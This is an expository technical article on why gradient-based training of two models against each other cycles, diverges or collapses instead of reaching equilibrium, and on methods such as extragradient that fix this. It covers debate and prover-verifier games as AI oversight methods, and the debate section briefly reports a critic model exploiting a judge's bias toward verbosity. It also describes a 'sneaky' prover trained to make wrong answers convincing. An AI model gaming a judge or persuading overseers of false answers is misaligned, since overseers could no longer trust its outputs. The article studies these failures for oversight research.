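# Non-convergence of gradient descent in adversarial two-player training

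## Two models trained against each other, and what convergence means

Adversarial two-player training fits two machine-learning models at the same time, with each model's score depending on how the other behaves. For example, an image generator can train against a forgery detector, or two language models can train by arguing before a judge. Such a setup is a mathematical game, and designers usually justify it by describing the game's equilibrium, a pair of behaviors that neither model could improve on by changing alone. Gradient-based training often fails to reach that equilibrium, and researchers call this failure non-convergence.

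Ordinary training involves one model and one loss, a number that measures how bad the model's outputs are. Gradient descent computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, moves the model's parameters a small step the opposite way, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent does this with gradients estimated from random batches of data. According to an informal summary in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020), it always converges to a critical point, where the gradient is zero, and avoids strict saddle points, where the loss would still fall in some direction.

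With a second model, each player's loss depends on both sets of parameters, but the player controls only its own. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) therefore treats the training as a game rather than an optimization problem. Each step by one model changes the other's loss surface. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) points out that the vector formed by stacking the two gradients need not be the gradient of any single function, so training may not steadily reduce any quantity. There is also no single number for tracking progress, since a detector's loss can rise either because the detector got worse or because the forgeries got better.

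### Equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain always equals the other's loss; any other game is general-sum. A strategy is a set of three probabilities, one for each move.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. In this game's only equilibrium, both players choose each move with probability 1/3. Every move earns 0 on average against that mix, so neither player gains by switching. If a player favors one move, the opponent can exploit it.

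Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the total the players could gain if each switched to a best response to the other's current strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, if both always play rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so exploitability is 2. If one always plays rock and the other mixes evenly, only the mixing player can gain by switching, and exploitability is 1. Exploitability is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In zero-sum games it is also called the duality gap.

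In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to its best strategy first, knowing that the follower will see it and respond as well as it can. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who commits to a single move loses every round. If the leader can commit to a mix of moves, its best choice is to play each with equal probability, which is also the Nash equilibrium strategy. Von Neumann's classic result shows that going first is no disadvantage in zero-sum games of this kind when players can mix their moves.

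In games between neural networks, the losses need not be convex in any player's parameters, so a Nash equilibrium may not exist, as Balduzzi and colleagues note. The realistic target for gradient methods is a local Nash equilibrium, where no player can lower its loss by making a small change to its own parameters alone.

### Gradient steps, update order and averages

The basic training method is gradient descent-ascent (GDA). Two players share an objective $f(x,y)$; one steps down its gradient and the other steps up:

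$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\nabla_x f(x_t, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\,\nabla_y f(x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. These updates are simultaneous because both players compute their gradients at the same point. With alternating updates, the second player computes its gradient at $(x_{t+1}, y_t)$, using the first player's new parameters.

Suppose Ben plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, while Ann plays each move a third of the time. Ann's gradient is the expected payoff of each move against Ben, which is 0 for rock, +0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors. A step of size 0.4 takes Ann to about 0.33 rock, 0.43 paper and 0.23 scissors. Under simultaneous updates, Ben's step uses Ann's old mix. Every move earns 0 against that mix, so Ben's probabilities don't change. Under alternating updates, Ben responds to Ann's new mix, which has more paper,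 and cuts rock from 0.50 to 0.42.

Whether the players update in turn or at the same time can determine whether training converges. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, studied regret matching, a family of learning rules used in several poker programs. They give a matrix game in which one such rule, from the same starting point, converges to a Nash equilibrium when the players take turns, but the duality gap stays bounded away from zero when they move simultaneously.

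Convergence also depends on whether one measures the last iterate (the parameters training ends with) or the average iterate (the average of all the parameters it passed through). If both players make the same move each round, cycling through rock, paper and scissors forever, the last iterate is always a single move, with exploitability 2, while the average iterate approaches the even mix, with exploitability 0. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) shows that gradient descent with a large step size does cycle through the pure moves of such games in a fixed order.

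Regret explains why average strategies can converge to equilibrium. A player's regret is the payoff that the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight, minus the payoff the player actually earned. If an opponent has played rock 12 times, paper 10 times and scissors 8 times, always playing paper would have earned 12 − 8 = 4, more than any other fixed choice. A player who broke even over those 30 rounds has a regret of 4. In a zero-sum game with simultaneous moves, the payoffs the two players received cancel when their regrets are added. The total regret divided by the number of rounds is therefore the sum of what each player could earn per round by playing the best response to the other's average strategy. This sum is the exploitability of the average strategies. So if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average strategies approach equilibrium, even if the current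 strategies do not.

According to *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023), time averages can converge to a Nash equilibrium whether play itself converges, recurs, diverges or behaves chaotically. The guarantee is weaker still outside zero-sum games. For general-sum games with two players and two actions, *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) proves only that average *payoffs* approach those of some Nash equilibrium.

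Averages are also awkward to use with neural networks. Averaging the weights of two networks does not produce a network that behaves like each of them half the time. To play the true average, a developer would have to keep old checkpoints and draw one at random for each use. Developers normally deploy the last iterate or one chosen checkpoint, and on tasks without an answer key they have no easy way to choose.

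### Three training games

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced, a generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample such as an image, and a discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that a sample came from the real data. They play

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

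For a fixed generator with output distribution $p_g$, the best discriminator is $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_g)$. Substituting it into the objective gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they match. At equilibrium, the generator therefore reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved convergence assuming that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every round and that updates act on $p_g$ itself. In their experiments, however, they updated network parameters, with one discriminator step per generator step. They also suggested that the generator maximize $\log D(G(z))$ for stronger gradients early in training, which makes the game general-sum. For actual networks, the objective is nonconvex in one player's parameters and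 nonconcave in the other's, so, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, the classical conditions for global convergence do not hold.

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Each agent maximizes its probability of winning, so the game is zero-sum. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a single language model for both roles. As Alice, the model solves a mathematics problem, and as Bob, it criticizes the solution. A weaker, frozen judge model votes eight times. If a fraction $r$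 of the votes goes to Alice, Alice's reward is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$, before penalties for format and length. These rewards sum to one instead of zero, which doesn't change the equilibria.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which the verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes. Their interests conflict only when the correct answer is no. A good verifier is complete, meaning that some prover can convince it of every true "yes", and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models solving grade-school math problems. Each round trains a small verifier to predict whether solutions are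 correct, then trains a prover to play either a "helpful" role, rewarded for convincing correct solutions, or a "sneaky" role, rewarded for convincing incorrect ones.

### Four outcomes that go by the name of instability

**Cycling** means that the parameters circle an equilibrium without approaching it. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* that alternating GDA does this in zero-sum matrix games with unbounded strategies if the steps are not too large. Hsieh and colleagues constructed two-dimensional games with a limit cycle that attracts the parameters from everywhere and contains no critical point.

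**Divergence** means that the distance from equilibrium grows. Simultaneous GDA diverges in the same matrix games. In rock-paper-scissors, probabilities cannot grow without limit, so the strategies move toward the border, where a player puts nearly all weight on one move. *On incremental deployability* (2018) shows that Hedge, a standard learning rule that shifts probability toward moves that have done well, moves away from the even mix, although the average of the strategies still converges to it.

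In **collapse**, behavior degenerates into something trivial. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator trained too long against a stale discriminator maps many noise values to the same sample, which is now usually called mode collapse. In preliminary debate runs without word limits, Kenton and colleagues saw Bob's critiques grow much longer and win on almost all prompts, because the judge was biased toward verbosity. Preventing such exploitation of the judge remains an open challenge, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

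Training that collapses may still have converged. Anil and colleagues point out that a verifier that ignores the prover entirely can be part of a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can establish a useful protocol alone. Similarly, if a referee mistakenly awards rock the win over everything, two players who always choose rock are at an equilibrium of the game as refereed. The problem in that case is the referee's scoring, not a failure to converge.

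Training can converge to a point that is not an equilibrium, where the parameters stop moving although a player could still gain by changing its own. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reports experiments in which GAN training settled at stable points that were saddle points of the generator's loss rather than minima. The generator could have lowered its loss by moving in some direction, but the joint dynamics of the two players kept it there.

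Exploitability of the last iterate, if one could compute it, would reveal cycling, divergence and a false resting point. It can miss collapse, because it is zero in the game with the bad referee. Detecting that case requires a comparison with the truth, which Kenton and colleagues could make on their mathematics problems but a developer cannot make on the questions debate is meant for.

### Why equilibrium proofs need a claim about training

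The case for debate and prover-verifier training as oversight methods rests largely on theorems about equilibria. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) count a debate protocol as successful if the answering debater is right on almost all questions at every equilibrium. They prove guarantees, under a stability condition, for their own protocol, in which an estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, for provers of unrestricted form, a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader amounts to completeness and soundness, but they have no formal guarantee of finding such an equilibrium efficiently for neural networks.

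These theorems describe what the models would do at an equilibrium, so they apply to a trained model only if training got near one. In 2018, Irving and colleagues hoped that training would get there, but wrote that it might fail if agents learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to a dishonest fluctuation. This is the same cycling as in rock-paper-scissors, with policies in place of moves. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes reaching an approximate global equilibrium an explicit claim that a developer would have to defend.

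Several kinds of evidence bear on that claim, and some support broader conclusions than others. Proofs in simple games can show that gradient steps fail even where the equilibrium is unique and known, which rules out network size and bad data as causes, but they do not show that large networks fail in the same way. Proofs about methods modified to fix the problem give conditions under which training converges, and they are useful only to the extent that those conditions are realistic. Hardness results rule out any efficient method that works on every game in a class, but a particular game in that class may still be easy. Controlled experiments show what happened to particular networks when researchers changed one ingredient, but not how widely the result applies. Tests of finished systems usually search for an opponent that beats the trained player. Finding a better response proves that the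 system is not at an equilibrium, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was too weak.

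## Proofs from simple games: why plain gradient steps cycle or spiral outward

In the smallest game where gradient descent-ascent fails, each player controls one number and the objective is $f(x,y)=xy$. Player $x$ tries to minimize the product and player $y$ tries to maximize it. The only Nash equilibrium is $(0,0)$, because at any other point at least one player can improve their result without limit. If $y$ is positive, for example, player $x$ can keep lowering the product by decreasing $x$.

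### One number per player

The derivative of $xy$ with respect to $x$ is $y$, and the derivative with respect to $y$ is $x$. Each player's step therefore depends only on where the other player is. With infinitely small steps, the parameters obey

$$\dot x=-y,\qquad \dot y=x,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2)=-2xy+2xy=0$$

The distance from equilibrium never changes, and the parameters go round a circle. Real training takes steps of some size $\eta$. If both players step simultaneously,

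$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(x_t-\eta y_t)^2+(y_t+\eta x_t)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

Each step follows the tangent to the circle, so it lands outside the circle. With $\eta=0.1$, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1% per step, and the distance itself grows about 1.64-fold over 100 steps. With $\eta=0.01$, covering the same time takes 1,000 steps, and the distance grows by only 5%. Shrinking the step size over time can limit the total growth, but each step still multiplies the squared distance by $1+\eta^2$, which is greater than 1, so no schedule brings the parameters closer to equilibrium than they started.

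Under alternating updates, one full round is

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_{t+1}\\ y_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\eta\\ \eta&1-\eta^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_t\\ y_t\end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant of this matrix is $(1-\eta^2)+\eta^2=1$, so the update preserves area, and a small patch of starting points cannot shrink onto the equilibrium. The update also leaves $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ unchanged, which confines the parameters to an ellipse as long as $\eta$ is below 2. From the starting point $(1,0)$ with $\eta=0.1$, the distance from equilibrium stays between about 0.98 and 1.03.

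The cycling theorem of Bailey and colleagues extends this calculation to every objective of the form $x^\top A y$, where $x$ and $y$ are vectors and $A$ is a matrix. Under alternating updates, almost every starting point is recurrent, meaning the parameters return arbitrarily close to it infinitely often. Bailey and colleagues point out that these updates are the same as leapfrog integration, a method for simulating planetary orbits that roughly conserves energy over long runs. Simultaneous updates still spiral outward in higher dimensions. A change of coordinates splits $x^\top A y$ into independent copies of the $xy$ game, one for each singular value $\sigma$ of $A$, and the squared distance in each copy grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2\sigma^2$ per step.

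Analyzing infinitely small steps also hides differences between training methods. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations* (Chavdarova, Jordan and Zampetakis, 2023) shows that gradient descent-ascent and the extragradient method have the same limit as the step size goes to zero, although extragradient converges on this game at ordinary step sizes.

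### A local test for other games

Near an equilibrium, most smooth games look linear, so a similar calculation works. Let each player minimize its own loss, $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$; in a zero-sum game, $\ell_1=f$ and $\ell_2=-f$. Write $w$ for both players' parameters, $\xi(w)$ for the two gradients stacked into one vector, and $J$ for the Jacobian of $\xi$ at the equilibrium $w^*$, which is the matrix of its first derivatives. A simultaneous step gives

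$$\xi(w)=(\nabla_x\ell_1,\ \nabla_y\ell_2),\qquad w_{t+1}-w^*\approx(I-\eta J)(w_t-w^*)$$

Balduzzi and colleagues split this matrix into a symmetric part $S=\tfrac12(J+J^\top)$ and an antisymmetric part $A=\tfrac12(J-J^\top)$. For any displacement $d$ from equilibrium, $d^\top A d=0$. The antisymmetric part therefore moves the parameters at right angles to the displacement, rotating them around the equilibrium, and only the symmetric part moves them directly toward or away from it. In the $xy$ game, $S$ is zero, so the gradient step has no component toward the equilibrium.

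*Potential games* have no antisymmetric part anywhere. They are easy to solve because both players are in effect descending one shared function, as *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) explains. *Hamiltonian games* have no symmetric part anywhere, and with infinitely small steps they conserve $\tfrac12\|\xi\|^2$, which in the $xy$ game is half the squared distance from equilibrium. Zero-sum games need not be Hamiltonian. For example, if one player chooses $x$ to minimize $x^2+y^2$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximize it, the game is zero-sum but has no rotation, because neither player's choice affects the other's gradient. Most games mix the two kinds of motion, and one cannot simply solve the two parts separately, because a game's gradient field cannot in general be written as the sum of a potential game's and a Hamiltonian game's, according to *On the Decomposition of Differential Game*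 (2024).

In a zero-sum game, the symmetric part contains only the curvature of $f$ in $x$ alone and in $y$ alone. All cross-derivatives, which describe how one player's move changes the other's gradient, are in the antisymmetric part. Any inward pull must therefore come from curvature in the players' own parameters.

To see whether steps of a given size converge, one looks at the eigenvalues of $J$, which may be complex numbers $a+ib$. The real part $a$ measures inward pull and the imaginary part $b$ measures rotation. The error shrinks if $|1-\eta(a+ib)|$ is below 1 for every eigenvalue. When all the real parts are positive, this means

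$$\eta<\frac{2a}{a^2+b^2}$$

for every eigenvalue. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, derived this condition, with the opposite sign convention, and found eigenvalues close to the imaginary axis in a small GAN. For a fixed pull $a$, the largest usable step shrinks roughly with the square of the rotation $b$.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested a game with weak pull and strong rotation, $\ell_1=\tfrac12x^2+10xy$ and $\ell_2=\tfrac12y^2-10xy$. Its eigenvalues are $1\pm10i$, so the step size must stay below $2/101$, or about 0.02, for gradient descent to converge. The table compares the growth factor from the formula with what they observed.

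| Step size | Distance after one step, as a multiple of the distance before | Observed behavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | Very slow convergence |
| 0.032 | 1.020 | Slow divergence |
| 0.1 | 1.345 | Rapid divergence |

A step size of 0.01 is nearly optimal here, yet it still needs about 460 steps to cut the distance to the equilibrium tenfold. Without the $10xy$ terms, a step size of 1 would reach the equilibrium in a single step. Rotation therefore slows training even where it converges, and a developer who tunes the step size for speed may cross the threshold into divergence.

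A point can pass the eigenvalue test without being an equilibrium. Take $f=-\tfrac12x^2+3xy-y^2$, with $x$ again minimizing. Both eigenvalues at $(0,0)$ have real part 0.5, so simultaneous steps smaller than $1/7$ converge there. However, with $y$ held at 0, player $x$'s loss is $-\tfrac12x^2$, which has its *maximum* at $x=0$. Player $x$ could gain by moving either way, but player $y$'s response then brings both players back toward $(0,0)$. The test is also local, so it gives no information about runs that start far from the point.

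### The same drift in probabilities

In the game $xy$, the parameters can grow without bound. Matching pennies is the natural comparison because its parameters are probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1. Two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the other player gets the opposite. At the only equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time.

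Suppose both use multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, which multiplies the weight on each move by $e^{\eta\cdot\text{payoff}}$ after every round and then rescales the weights into probabilities. Let $u$ be the matcher's log-odds of playing heads, and $v$ the other player's. The updates become

$$u_{t+1}=u_t+2\eta\tanh(v_t/2),\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t-2\eta\tanh(u_t/2)$$

Near the even mix, $\tanh(v/2)$ is about $v/2$, and this is the $xy$ game again, with the same growth factor of $1+\eta^2$. Further out, the right measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the equilibrium to the current strategies, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Added over the two players, it equals

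$$K(u,v)=\ln\cosh(u/2)+\ln\cosh(v/2)$$

The update is always perpendicular to the gradient of $K$. Since $K$ is strictly convex, a step in that direction increases it, so every round takes the players further from equilibrium, whatever the step size. The increase per round does not shrink to zero while the strategies stay away from the boundary, so they eventually approach it. In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved this movement away from equilibrium for zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, one where each player uses every move with positive probability.

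The players keep moving near the border. A player with log-odds of 6 plays heads 99.75% of the time. With $\eta=0.1$ the log-odds can change by at most 0.2 per round, so even if heads starts losing at once, the player needs at least 30 rounds to return to even odds. If training stopped at a random round, at least one player would probably be nearly predictable.

With infinitely small steps, $K$ stays constant and the players circle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved this for a large family of rules called "follow the regularized leader". Each player adds up the payoff that every move would have earned so far, then chooses the mixed strategy with the highest total payoff minus a convex penalty. An entropy penalty gives the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, and a squared-distance penalty gives a form of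 gradient ascent. (Because the payoffs accumulate and the penalty does not, its influence fades with time, unlike that of a fixed penalty for leaving a reference policy.)

Their proof uses the same two facts as the argument for alternating updates. The motion preserves volume when measured in accumulated payoff differences instead of probabilities, and if the game has an interior equilibrium, a quantity like $K$ stays constant. Together these imply that almost every run repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, even if the two players use different penalties. If there is no interior equilibrium, the players gradually abandon the moves that no equilibrium uses and then keep shifting among the rest. Convergence is possible only when the game has a single equilibrium and it consists of pure moves.

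Convergence is harder still when players see only each other's actual moves and not the probabilities behind them. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning* (Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai, 2020) studies games with two moves per player whose only equilibrium is fully mixed. It considers learning rules whose regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, the best achievable rate against an arbitrary opponent. If each rule also responds only to the opponent's average past play, and does so monotonically, the players' mixed strategies cannot converge to equilibrium with probability one. The problem arises even when the opponent already plays the equilibrium strategy. An opponent who flips a fair coin 10,000 times will typically be about 50 heads away from an even split. A rule with optimal regret has to react to imbalances of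 that size in case they reflect a real bias, so it keeps swinging in response to chance. The theorem also covers several optimistic rules that do converge when players can see the exact probabilities.

### Why averages converge in zero-sum games

Written out, the regret argument for averages in zero-sum games takes only a few lines. Let player 1 receive $x^\top A y$ and player 2 receive its negative, where $x$ and $y$ are mixed strategies. Over $T$ rounds of simultaneous play, the two regrets are

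$$R_1=\max_x\sum_t x^\top A y_t-\sum_t x_t^\top A y_t,\qquad R_2=\sum_t x_t^\top A y_t-\min_y\sum_t x_t^\top A y$$

In the sum $R_1+R_2$, the payoffs the players actually received cancel. Payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, so facing $y_1,\dots,y_T$ in turn earns a fixed strategy $x$ the same total as facing the average $\bar y$ for $T$ rounds. Therefore

$$\frac{R_1+R_2}{T}=\max_x x^\top A\bar y-\min_y \bar x^\top A y$$

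The right-hand side is the duality gap of the average strategies. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a standard bound for multiplicative weights that shows how fast this gap closes. In rock-paper-scissors, with a suitable step size, each player's regret per round is at most about 0.042 after 10,000 rounds, so the exploitability of the average strategies is at most 0.084.

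In the $xy$ game, the averaged iterates converge when the iterates stay bounded, but not when they spiral outward. Each simultaneous step changes $y$ by $\eta x_t$, so the average of $x$ over $T$ steps equals $(y_T-y_0)/(\eta T)$. Because $y_T$ oscillates with exponentially growing amplitude, the average diverges too. Under alternating updates, $y_T$ stays bounded, so the average approaches zero at rate $1/T$.

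Alternation also limits regret directly. If we count each player's payoff twice per round, before and after that player moves, then in $xy$, player $x$'s total payoff over a run equals $(x_T^2-x_0^2)/\eta$, which depends only on where $x$ started and ended. The player's regret against any fixed choice $c$ is at most $(x_0-c)^2/\eta$, however long the game lasts. Bailey and colleagues proved this in general, for any behavior by the opponent.

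In a game with probabilities, a gradient step can overshoot the border, and the algorithm must then project the result back to the nearest valid strategy. This breaks the neat accounting. Earlier proofs of the $1/T$ rate for alternating gradient descent-ascent in such games therefore required an interior equilibrium or a starting point close to equilibrium. Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026), in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, removed both conditions. For every finite two-player zero-sum matrix game, every starting point and every $T$, they proved

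$$\text{duality gap of the averages}\le\frac{15}{2\eta T},\qquad 0<\eta\le\frac{\delta}{2\sqrt2\,L}$$

Here $L$ is an upper bound on the largest singular value of the payoff matrix, and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the equilibrium. $\delta$ is small if the equilibrium uses some move very rarely, or if an unused move is only slightly worse than the ones in use. The proof tracks an energy much like $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ and shows that collisions with the border add only a limited total amount to it. The proof checker Lean verified the result. The known rate for simultaneous updates is $1/\sqrt T$, so alternation alone brings a speed-up. The result is hard to use in practice because a developer would normally have to solve the game to know $\delta$, and a small $\delta$ requires very small steps.

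The same paper shows that the averaging is necessary. Its example is a game of matching pennies in which the minimizing player starts at 75% heads and the other at 50%. For any step size up to 1/2, the duality gap of the current strategies never falls below 1/2, while the gap of the averaged strategies is at most $5/(4\eta T)$. With a step size of 1 or more, both players end up switching between always heads and always tails, and the gap of the current strategies is 2, the largest possible.

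These guarantees do not extend to averaging a neural network's weights, because the proof relies on payoffs being linear in whatever is averaged. Averaging parameters also works when $f$ is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, but a network's loss is generally neither. For example, a generator with one parameter $\theta$ might always output the number $\theta$ and be trained on data that are half $-1$ and half $+1$. If training alternates between $\theta=-1$ and $\theta=+1$, drawing a checkpoint at random reproduces the data distribution exactly, but averaging the parameters gives 0, which never occurs in the data.

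Drawing checkpoints at random makes payoffs linear again, but it does not fully restore the guarantee. The proof also requires low regret compared with every alternative network, which gradient descent does not guarantee when the loss is not convex.

### General-sum games

In a general-sum game, one player's payoff no longer cancels the other's, so the argument for averages fails. This matters for prover-verifier games and for GANs trained with the modified generator loss, neither of which is zero-sum. A weaker result still holds. If all players have vanishing regret, the record of their joint moves approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, as Hartline explains. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared source draws all the players' moves jointly, and no player could gain by committing in advance to one fixed move instead. This can rule out very little, since Mertikopoulos and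 colleagues cite a result that such an equilibrium may consist entirely of moves that are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does.

*Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Lloyd Shapley, 1964) gives the classic example of averages that never settle. In a common version of the game, Ann and Ben each pick 1, 2 or 3. Ann earns 1 if the numbers are equal. Ben earns 1 if his number is the next one after Ann's, with 1 following 3. All other payoffs are 0. At the only Nash equilibrium, both choose evenly at random. Under fictitious play, each player always picks the best response to the other's past frequencies. If both start at 1, Ben soon moves to 2, then Ann moves to 2, then Ben moves to 3, and the cycle continues. Each run of repeated moves must outweigh a longer history than the one before, so the runs lengthen roughly geometrically and the frequencies keep swinging. Julia Robinson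 had proved in 1951 that in zero-sum games the frequencies under fictitious play do approach equilibrium.

Failing to reach a Nash equilibrium doesn't necessarily hurt the players. Every pair of moves in this loop gives either Ann or Ben a payoff of 1 and the other 0, so their combined payoff is 1 per round, compared with 2/3 at equilibrium.

Learning can also be chaotic, with tiny differences in starting conditions growing until two runs bear no resemblance to each other. Bailey and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Cheung and Piliouras that simultaneous updates amplify small differences exponentially in zero-sum games. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two-Person Game*, found chaos in a continuous-time model of two players learning zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, and long chaotic episodes when they changed the payoffs to make the game non-zero-sum. Galla and Farmer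 (2013), in *Complex Dynamics in Learning Complicated Games*, randomly generated two-player games with many moves. Depending on the players' memory and how far their payoffs conflicted, learning converged to a unique point, had a huge number of possible resting points, or was chaotic. These simulations show that chaos can occur in games that weren't specially constructed, but they covered one family of learning rules and don't show how common chaos is when large networks train against each other.

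Two impossibility theorems apply to whole classes of learning rules. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) considered rules in which each player knows its own payoffs and sees the others' current strategies but does not use the others' payoffs. Ordinary gradient training works this way, since each model follows the gradient of its own loss. They proved that no such rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The theorem assumes smooth, deterministic motion in continuous time that depends only on the current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that players who experiment at random and remember some past play can avoid this limitation.

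A developer who trains both models can also use both losses to compute each update. *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) shows that even this does not guarantee convergence in every game. The theorem covers update rules in continuous or discrete time. A rule may use every player's payoffs, but it must be deterministic and continuous, and the current mixed strategies must determine what comes next. For some games, no such rule converges to Nash equilibrium from every starting point. Those games are degenerate, which roughly means that they depend on exact ties between payoffs. For approximate equilibria, however, convergence is impossible, below some fixed level of approximation, on a set of games large enough that randomly drawn payoffs would land in it with positive probability. The theorem rules out a universal method, but a method can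 still work on a narrower class of games, as extragradient does on two-player zero-sum matrix games.

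## Proofs for optimistic and extragradient methods

The extragradient and optimistic gradient methods both converge to the equilibrium of the $xy$ game, where gradient descent-ascent circles or spirals outward. Korpelevich published extragradient in 1976, and Popov published the optimistic method in 1980. Daskalakis and colleagues applied the optimistic method to adversarial networks in *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017).

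Both methods keep the players' losses as they are and change only which gradients the players follow. As before, $w$ stands for both players' parameters and $\xi(w)$ for their stacked gradients, so a simultaneous step of gradient descent-ascent is $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\xi(w_t)$. An extragradient step is

$$\tilde w_t=w_t-\eta\,\xi(w_t),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\xi(\tilde w_t)$$

The players take a trial step to $\tilde w_t$, measure the gradients there, return to $w_t$ and make the real step with those gradients. This costs two gradient evaluations per step. The optimistic method saves one of them by reusing the previous gradient:

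$$w_{t+1}=w_t-2\eta\,\xi(w_t)+\eta\,\xi(w_{t-1})$$

### Why the trial step pulls inward

In the $xy$ game, the trial point is $(x_t-\eta y_t,\ y_t+\eta x_t)$, so the real step is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t-\eta^2x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t-\eta^2y_t$$

Without the $\eta^2$ terms, this would be plain gradient descent-ascent. The extra terms point straight at the equilibrium. They appear because the gradient turns slightly between the current point and the trial point. Squaring and adding gives

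$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=\left((1-\eta^2)^2+\eta^2\right)(x_t^2+y_t^2)=(1-\eta^2+\eta^4)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

With $\eta=0.1$, each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.9901, and the distance falls to about 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps. Extragradient converges here for any step size below 1. It converges fastest at about 0.71, where each step removes a quarter of the squared distance. Above 1, the inward correction overshoots and the parameters move outward.

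The optimistic method steps along a forecast of the next gradient, which it computes by adding the latest change, $\xi(w_t)-\xi(w_{t-1})$, to the current gradient. If it starts with no earlier gradient, its first step is a plain gradient step and moves away from the equilibrium. But after 100 steps with $\eta=0.1$, its distance from the equilibrium has fallen to about 0.61 of the starting value, as with extragradient, using half as many gradient evaluations. It works less well than extragradient with large steps, since in this game it converges only for step sizes below $1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58.

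### The implicit step that both methods approximate

Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, explain both methods as approximations of the proximal-point method, which uses the gradient at the point where the step *ends*:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\xi(w_{t+1})$$

A proximal-point step, read backward from $w_{t+1}$ to $w_t$, is a plain gradient step with the sign reversed. In the $xy$ game, a plain gradient step with either sign multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $1+\eta^2$, so a proximal-point step divides it by the same factor. The method therefore converges for every step size. With $\eta=10$, the distance shrinks about tenfold per step.

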